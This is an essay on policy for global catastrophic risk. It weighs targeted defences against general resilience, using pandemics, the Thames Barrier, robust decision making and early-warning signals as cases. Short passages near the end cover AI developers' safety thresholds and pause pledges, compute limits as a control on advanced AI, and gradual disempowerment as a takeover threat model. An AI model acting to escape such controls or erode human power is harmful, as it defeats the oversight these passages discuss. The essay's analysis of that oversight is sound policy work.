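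Research can also raise *q*. A government that doesn't yet know which pathway to block may be able to find out, and a targeted measure would then be worthwhile. Research on one threat can also help against a similar one. Before 2020, researchers working on vaccines for MERS, another coronavirus disease, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in a useful shape. Several COVID-19 vaccines used the same technique.

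Treaties can cover hazards that don't exist yet. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from any pathogen, so its drafters didn't have to predict which one a state might choose. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. A treaty is much more useful when other countries can see violations, as they can with a missile silo but often can't with a laboratory.

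These successes are a biased sample, because people tend to attempt a targeted solution where the pathway is already clear. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before people eradicated it. Anyone planning a targeted defense against an engineered virus that nobody has made yet would know much less about it.

### The case for food and infrastructure resilience

General measures do best when several things go wrong together. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), argues that a combination of threats may be more dangerous than any single one. When COVID-19 arrived, parts of Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia were suffering one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Together, lockdowns and locusts put far more stress on food supplies than either might have alone. A large solar storm could cause widespread power cuts,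 and a very large tsunami could destroy ports that the world's food trade depends on.

Nobody could plan separately for every possible combination, but people would need food, water and electricity after most of them. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend keeping backups of critical infrastructure, dividing it into modules, and keeping a variety of ways to respond to a disruption. For example, a country might grow several staple crops with different weaknesses, or build a power grid that can split into separate parts when one area fails.

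Another advantage of such measures is that people can test them. Harvests fail and grids break down fairly often, so officials can discover that a reserve has rotted or a generator won't start. A measure against one unprecedented pathway may never face a real test before it is needed.

General measures also depend on forecasts, even if nobody writes them down. A six-month food reserve is enough only if farming resumes within six months, which it might not in a nuclear winter. A planner who has never thought about particular disasters may also choose backups that fail in the same disaster as the main system, as most of the generators at Fukushima did. It seems best to test the design of general measures against many imagined scenarios, without expecting any one scenario to be right.

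### Governing a vulnerable or fragile world

Bostrom's answer to the vulnerable world hypothesis is general in a different way, in that it would work against dangerous inventions without anyone having to predict them. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of his paper, quotes his view that general protection would require both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

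Bostrom argues that weaker measures would not be enough. If somebody invented an easy way for one person to commit mass murder, and a programme against extremism halved the number of people who would use it, he thinks the risk might fall by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether an attacker could kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to thousands. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, that reduction would prevent the devastation in only 5–10% of cases.

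The strongest argument for Bostrom's proposal is that some inventions might leave no alternative. A comment on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses how limited this claim is. Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious person could use some biotechnology to start a pandemic that killed billions. He also says the strength of the reason to build such a system is roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he discusses the system's disadvantages.

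A government able to watch everyone might become a permanent dictatorship, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. Nobody has good evidence for the probabilities involved, but suppose that the world has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, that devastation would then be almost certain, and that surveillance and global governance would prevent it 80% of the time. These measures would reduce the risk of devastation by about 8 percentage points. If they also created a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, they would do more harm than good, especially since Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

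Manheim reaches some contrary conclusions from his fragile world hypothesis. He agrees that effective global governance and restrictions on technological development could plausibly reduce the danger. But he argues that preventive policing and making people's motives more alike would not, because fragile systems can fail without anyone wanting to cause harm. He would instead put more research money into technologies that make systems resilient, and ask how the products of other research might fail and what would fail with them.

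The two programmes could conflict. If every police force relied on one worldwide surveillance network, Bostrom's solution would create the kind of shared dependence that worries Manheim. Manheim gives the small example of Salesforce, a software company whose outage briefly stopped its customers' sales work across many industries. Conversely, keeping many independent suppliers of a dangerous technology might make it more resilient but harder to police.

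Manheim also says that targeted measures should replace general ones if people can easily anticipate how systems will fail, because specific backups for those failures would be less expensive than general resilience. This is another form of the break-even model. He thinks general resilience is currently the better choice for most systems, because failures have historically been hard to anticipate. Meanwhile, he recommends cheap steps, such as looking for hidden dependence and reducing it where possible.

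### The precautionary rule

A government could also refuse to allow new risks. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict version of this idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under their rule, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. Taleb and colleagues would apply the rule only to "ruin", meaning harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. For local or recoverable harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

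They argue that small risks of ruin are unacceptable because people take them repeatedly. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, doing it once may seem reasonable. But if a hundred laboratories each did it once a year, the chance of ruin within a century would be:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent, so on their view no finite benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

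The rule is very useful to anyone who can't predict how a catastrophe would come about. Taleb and colleagues think that scientists who study how a system is connected can often tell whether harm could spread worldwide, even without knowing what the harm would be. They therefore worry less about nuclear power, whose dangers they consider comparatively limited and well understood, than about genetically modified crops, which they want to restrict severely.

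The main difficulty is that refusing to act can also lead to ruin. A ban on modified crops might prevent an ecological disaster, but it might also keep farmers from planting a variety that could survive a new blight. If both choices carry some chance of infinite harm, the size of the harm gives no reason to prefer either one. Choosing then requires estimating which chance is larger, and that takes the kind of forecast the rule was supposed to avoid.

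The crop example also shows how much the rule depends on which suspicions people take seriously. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved modified crops are more dangerous to eat than others. Taleb and colleagues would answer that past experience can't rule out ruin, but the same is true of many other technologies that spread around the world. The rule is most persuasive where an action has a modest benefit, a plausible way to cause worldwide harm and a safer alternative. It doesn't help with natural hazards or with the nuclear weapons that states already have.

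### Preparedness and COVID-19

COVID-19 provided a rare test of preparedness across many countries, though only of preparedness for epidemics. The Global Health Security Index of 2019 had scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both suffered badly. *Pandemic preparedness*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that countries with good scores on traditional measures were often the hardest hit, judging by their counts of cases and deaths. That comparison is unfair to rich countries, which have older populations and tend to count cases and deaths more completely.

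Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022). They took estimates of infections and deaths, corrected for under-reporting, for 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, and adjusted them for differences such as age, income and climate. They then looked for associations with 12 indices of preparedness, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

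The preparedness indices, including the Global Health Security Index, had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022) adds that hospital capacity, universal health care, democracy and income inequality showed no significant relationship either. (IHME is the research institute that produced the estimates.)

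Trust was linked to fewer infections. If trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, and if trust caused the difference, there might have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide. For trust between people, the figure is 40.3%, with a range of 24% to 51%. Bollyky and colleagues also found that trust was associated with higher vaccination rates in middle-income and high-income countries, which suggests one way it might help. If trust does help, it is an unusually general safeguard, because people who trust officials and one another should also cope better with a blackout or a food shortage.

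Concluding much more than this is risky, because countries with high trust differ from others in many ways and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. Bulgaria had more than 4 deaths per 1,000 people, and neighbouring Turkey had fewer than half as many.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Global Health*) later found, however, that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age structure. Some of these researchers had helped to produce the index, and their finding is also only an association. The choice of adjustments may explain part of the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who held income constant. If money helps partly by paying for preparedness, holding income constant hides some of the benefit of preparedness.

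The indices may also have measured the wrong things. The World Health Organization's evaluations, which also failed to predict outcomes, were meant to help each country plan, not to rank countries. An inspector can check that a country has laboratories and an emergency plan, but not whether its leaders will follow the plan. Preparedness may still be useful, but a figure like the general measure's 30% doesn't deserve much confidence, even for a familiar kind of hazard. The indices' performance during COVID-19 is also weak evidence about the value of food reserves or water pumps, because the pandemic didn't test whether people could survive without basic services.

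### No survivors and adaptive adversaries

General resilience does little against a hazard that leaves no survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the examples of a deadly gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet and a toxin that spreads through the atmosphere. Food stores would be useless in either case. If half of the total risk came from hazards like these, a general measure that removed 30% of the rest would remove only 15% of the total, and the break-even point for the targeted measure would fall from 37.5% to about 19%.

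Shelters could help against hazards that people carry, such as a virus, but researchers disagree about how much. Karim Jebari has proposed isolated underground refuges that are always occupied. Nick Beckstead thinks new shelters would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. His objection is weaker for a disaster that lasts for years, since a submarine crew would run out of food.

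Shelters would work even less well against an adversary who wants to kill everyone and can learn where they are. But the adversary can adapt to targeted measures too. If an attacker who found one route blocked had a 50% chance of succeeding by another, the targeted measure would remove only 40% of the risk even when the forecast was right. The forecast would then have to be right more than 75% of the time for the targeted measure to beat a general measure that still removed 30%. The general measure would probably lose much of its effect as well, so the adversary's ability to adapt doesn't clearly favour either kind of measure.

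The objection is to relying on resilience, but some general measures work at the prevention layer, such as looking for new dangers before they appear and making sure warnings reach people who can act on them. Others limit something that many attacks would need. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention access to computing power as a possible point of control over advanced AI. Such a limit could block many routes of attack at once, including some nobody has imagined, but only while an adversary needs what it limits.

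## Preparedness that changes as evidence arrives

A government deciding whether to guard against one threat or against any threat can start with a reasonable policy, watch what happens and change course if the forecast turns out to be wrong. This is easy to do badly, because officials may notice too late that circumstances have changed, or notice in time and do nothing.

### Robust decision making

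Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. Analysts usually agree on the most likely future and look for the best policy for it. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND instead look for a policy that does reasonably well in a very wide range of futures. Their method, robust decision making, goes roughly as follows:

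1. List the uncertain facts, the available policies and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. Use a computer model to simulate the policies in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Pick a policy that seems to do well, then search for the futures in which it does worst.
4. Work out what those futures have in common and revise the policy to cope with them.
5. Repeat until time, money or ideas run out. Then ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

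They measure a policy's failure by its "regret", which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. If human welfare improves by 2% a year but could have improved by 3%, the regret is one percentage point. On their scale, that is roughly the difference between repeating the whole twentieth century and living through a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

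Their example is how hard to push for cleaner technology as the world economy grows. They tested 16 fixed policies, from doing nothing to a crash programme, and judged the results by four standards, some of which counted only rich countries and some of which left out the environment. Every policy failed badly in many futures by at least one standard. Mild policies did too little when pollution was a serious threat, and the crash programme wasted money when the problem would have largely gone away without it.

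One mild policy did well in all three futures modelled on another group's well-known scenarios, and in one of them it averted a collapse. But it could fail catastrophically if the assumptions behind that scenario changed slightly. A planner who had tested it against only those three scenarios would have been much too confident in it.

They then tried policies that change over time. The first set a milestone for 2010, after which pollution per unit of output had to fall as fast as output grew. Governments would adjust their measures every year to achieve this. In one future found by the computer, the environment was very resilient, but cutting pollution in developing countries cost about ten times as much as in the past. Sticking to the milestone ruined those countries' economies. Welfare fell by 7% a year when the best policy would have raised it by 6%, a regret of 13 percentage points.

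So they added a "safety valve", which relaxes the milestone if meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP a year. The revised policy had a regret above two percentage points in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, pollution led to waves of epidemics and welfare fell by 10% a year, though it would have fallen by 2% a year even under the best available policy. Across the 51 futures, the policy that did best on average had looser milestones but enforced them whatever the cost.

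Probabilities come in only at the end. Lempert and colleagues calculated that each of the 51 bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before the stricter policy became the better choice. Together, the bad futures would then have a probability of about:

(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19%

Two people who put this probability at 3% and 12% can therefore both support the safety valve. This is the method's greatest strength, because people rarely agree on such numbers even after months of discussion, as the 2022 tournament showed.

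The method still depends on judgements about what is plausible. The researchers generated 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the population assumptions in them seemed unrealistic. That is sensible in a study of pollution, but in a study of extinction a similar filter could remove the futures that matter most. Also, if everyone dies whatever the government does, every policy has a regret of zero, so the method doesn't count that future as a failure. Lempert and colleagues suggest that analysts who find a future with no good options should look for policies that nobody has listed yet.

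Their model is very simple, and they offer no policy recommendations. They also assume that future leaders will notice environmental damage once a threshold has been crossed and then respond sensibly, but an existential catastrophe may leave no chance to respond at that point.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

An adaptive pathways plan sets out several possible sequences of measures and when to switch between them. It needs signposts, which are things to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which people have agreed to act.

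London's flood plan is the best-known example. The movable Thames Barrier and the defences around it protect more than 1.4 million people. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) says that the sea there could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 if climate change is severe. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that the planners chose pathways because future water levels were deeply uncertain and building costs were high and could not be recovered. A new barrier might prove needlessly large or soon be too small to help.

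The plan dates from 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten. The signposts include sea level, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes at risk.

Another useful signpost is how often the Barrier closes. Brand and Haigh, who worked on a tool for projecting future closures, report that the average must stay at or below 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. But planners can't wait for the fiftieth closure before they order a replacement. The trigger has to come earlier:

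trigger = limit − (yearly increase × years needed to respond)

Suppose that the number of closures per year rises by one each year, and that choosing and building a new barrier takes 30 years. To have the barrier ready when closures reach 50 a year, the planners should act when closures reach 20 a year. If the increase doubles to two a year just after they act, closures will reach 50 a year in 15 years, when the planners are halfway through the work. A trigger therefore still relies on a forecast, although a less demanding one than a prediction for 2100.

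The first full review changed several dates, and some of the main corrections were to estimates of how long planning and building take rather than to estimates of sea level. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The successor has to be working by 2070. Defences upstream of the Barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065, and planning the upgrades downstream will take 10 to 15 years instead of 5.

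The review also found that the options for the Barrier had become more similar in their costs and benefits. The plan had favoured two of them, but the Agency now intends to keep all the options open until the decision. This is an advantage over a fixed plan, which might have committed London to one of the two favourites.

The Thames is close to an ideal case, however, because the sea rises slowly and is easy to measure, and the rest of Britain could help London recover from a flood. The most expensive decision has also not been made yet, so we don't know whether the government will act when the time comes.

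### Warning signals before a tipping point

Some systems may show warning signs even if nobody knows where the danger is. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, stress makes the valley shallower as the system approaches a tipping point. The ball then rolls back more slowly after each push, which scientists call critical slowing down.

Suppose that a share *a* of any disturbance remains after a week, and new random shocks arrive every week. If *x* is how far the system is from its normal state, then:

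*x*(next week) = *a* × *x*(this week) + new shock

As *a* approaches 1, the effects of old shocks last longer and pile up:

| Share left after a week (*a*) | Weeks until half has gone | Typical fluctuation, compared with one week's shock |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 7 | 2.3 times |
| 99% | 69 | 7.1 times |

Even without knowing the causes, an analyst could therefore look for larger fluctuations and for measurements that increasingly resemble those of the week before. Ecologists gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and saw such signals more than a year before its food web changed.

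Arnscheidt and colleagues note that, outside experiments, such signals have often worked better in retrospect than in prediction. One likely reason is that researchers tend to study records they already know ended in collapse. Any system will sometimes drift far from normal by chance, and the drift can look like slowing down. If researchers examine only the systems that then collapsed, they won't see how many others drifted in the same way and recovered.

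Data are also scarce. With 50 yearly measurements and a true *a* of 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 12 percentage points, so an analyst could easily miss a rise to 60%. The system might already have tipped by the time the change was obvious.

Even a perfect signal would warn of only some kinds of catastrophe, because a sudden shock can knock a system out of a stable state even if its resilience hasn't declined. In the imaginary pandemic of 2045, slower recovery from ordinary power cuts might have shown that the grid was fragile, but it wouldn't have warned of the laboratory accident.

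### Near misses and exercises

Signposts help only with pathways that somebody has thought to watch. One way to find others is to study near misses. In December 1974, a TWA crew descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

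Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, so the system lets pilots describe their mistakes to people who have no power to punish them. Pilots who report usually also get some protection from penalties if the mistake was unintentional.

A near miss can reveal a path to catastrophe that would have seemed absurd beforehand. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American early-warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. An analyst drawing a fault tree might have included a faulty radar but not an exercise that officers would mistake for a real attack.

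Near misses are harder to use as evidence about probability. Officers found out within minutes that the 1979 attack warning was false, which could mean that the safeguards were good or that the world was lucky. Governments keep many nuclear incidents secret for decades, so other countries can't learn from them the way airlines learn from each other's incidents. Some hazards may have no near misses, because the first failure would be catastrophic.

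Exercises can explore events that have never come close to happening. Lempert and colleagues asked RAND experts to invent surprises that might defeat the safety valve policy. The experts suggested a technological leap, a worldwide epidemic and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. The policy held up fairly well. But the researchers could represent each of these surprises with a simple change to their model, and the worst surprises may not fit a model so easily.

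Preparedness exercises benefit from an opponent who is trying to win. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked with missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking much of the American fleet in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They did this because thousands of people still had training to complete, but the decision also shows how easily an institution can set aside an unwelcome result.

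### Thresholds and who enforces them

Several developers of advanced AI have set triggers in advance by publishing safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has such a capability, the framework requires stronger safeguards. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a threshold, because those who expect no model to reach it also expect it to burden them little.

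In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic went further and pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the pause may only put a less careful company in front. But the pledge was most likely to matter in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to continue without adequate safeguards, so an exception for close races removes much of its value.

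The exception is somewhat like the safety valve in the pollution study, which did well in most futures but did worse than strict milestones in the few where it failed badly. The comparison is a reason to ask how bad the futures are in which an exception applies, though it proves nothing about AI.

A trigger binds only if someone enforces it, and a company can change a rule it set for itself. Public plans have a milder version of the same weakness. In a press release about the updated Thames plan, Julia Brown, who chaired its advisory group, said the Environment Agency owns just 12% of the estuary's flood defences. The Agency depends on landowners and other organisations to do much of the work, and some of them told it that it wasn't clear enough who was responsible for what.

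Usually no institution is clearly responsible for managing the risk of a global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend that governments and international bodies set up central offices to take charge of these risks, monitor them and plan responses. Such an office would be more useful if it controlled money or legal powers. For example, a government could set aside money in advance for a new flood barrier, or require an outside inspector's approval before a laboratory began a certain kind of experiment.

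Stricter enforcement of triggers set in advance isn't always better. One such trigger is a rule that a country must launch its missiles when its computers detect an attack. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly doubted his computers. If such a rule had been enforced automatically, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Automatic enforcement is safest when the response is easy to reverse, as when a stock exchange suspends trading for fifteen minutes. When the response can't be reversed, people need time to check the signal.

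### When there is no time to learn

Adaptation can work only if:

time between the signal and the point of no return > time to agree + time to act

On the Thames, the warning time is several decades. For a nuclear attack it may be less than half an hour, so almost everything useful has to be done beforehand.

A slower catastrophe can also leave too little time to respond if it stays hidden. Suppose an engineered virus causes no symptoms for 120 days, and the number of infected people doubles every five days, starting from one. By the time the first person falls ill, the number has doubled 24 times and about 17 million people have the virus. If the spread doesn't slow down, more than 4 billion will have it 40 days later, and even the COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than that to develop.

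Better monitoring can lengthen the warning. If scientists found the virus in city sewage 30 days before anyone fell ill, only about 260,000 people would have it and the warning would be 70 days instead of 40. That still isn't long enough to develop a vaccine from scratch, but it might be enough to distribute stockpiled protective equipment. Governments would have to pay for the equipment and the monitoring before they had any evidence of the virus.

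Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because people learn most reliably from mistakes they survive. In the model that Lempert and colleagues used, nobody can observe the level at which pollution starts to damage the environment until the world reaches it. If crossing such a level were fatal, the evidence would come too late to use. The only protection would be to stay well below the lowest level where the danger might plausibly begin, which would mean giving up some benefits to avoid a threshold that might not exist.

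Adaptation can fail even when a process is gradual and visible, if the process weakens the people who would have to respond. Under gradual disempowerment, governments could watch their dependence on human workers decline for decades, yet they might postpone action until voters and workers no longer had the power to insist on it. A trigger for action would have to take effect while most people still saw little reason to act.
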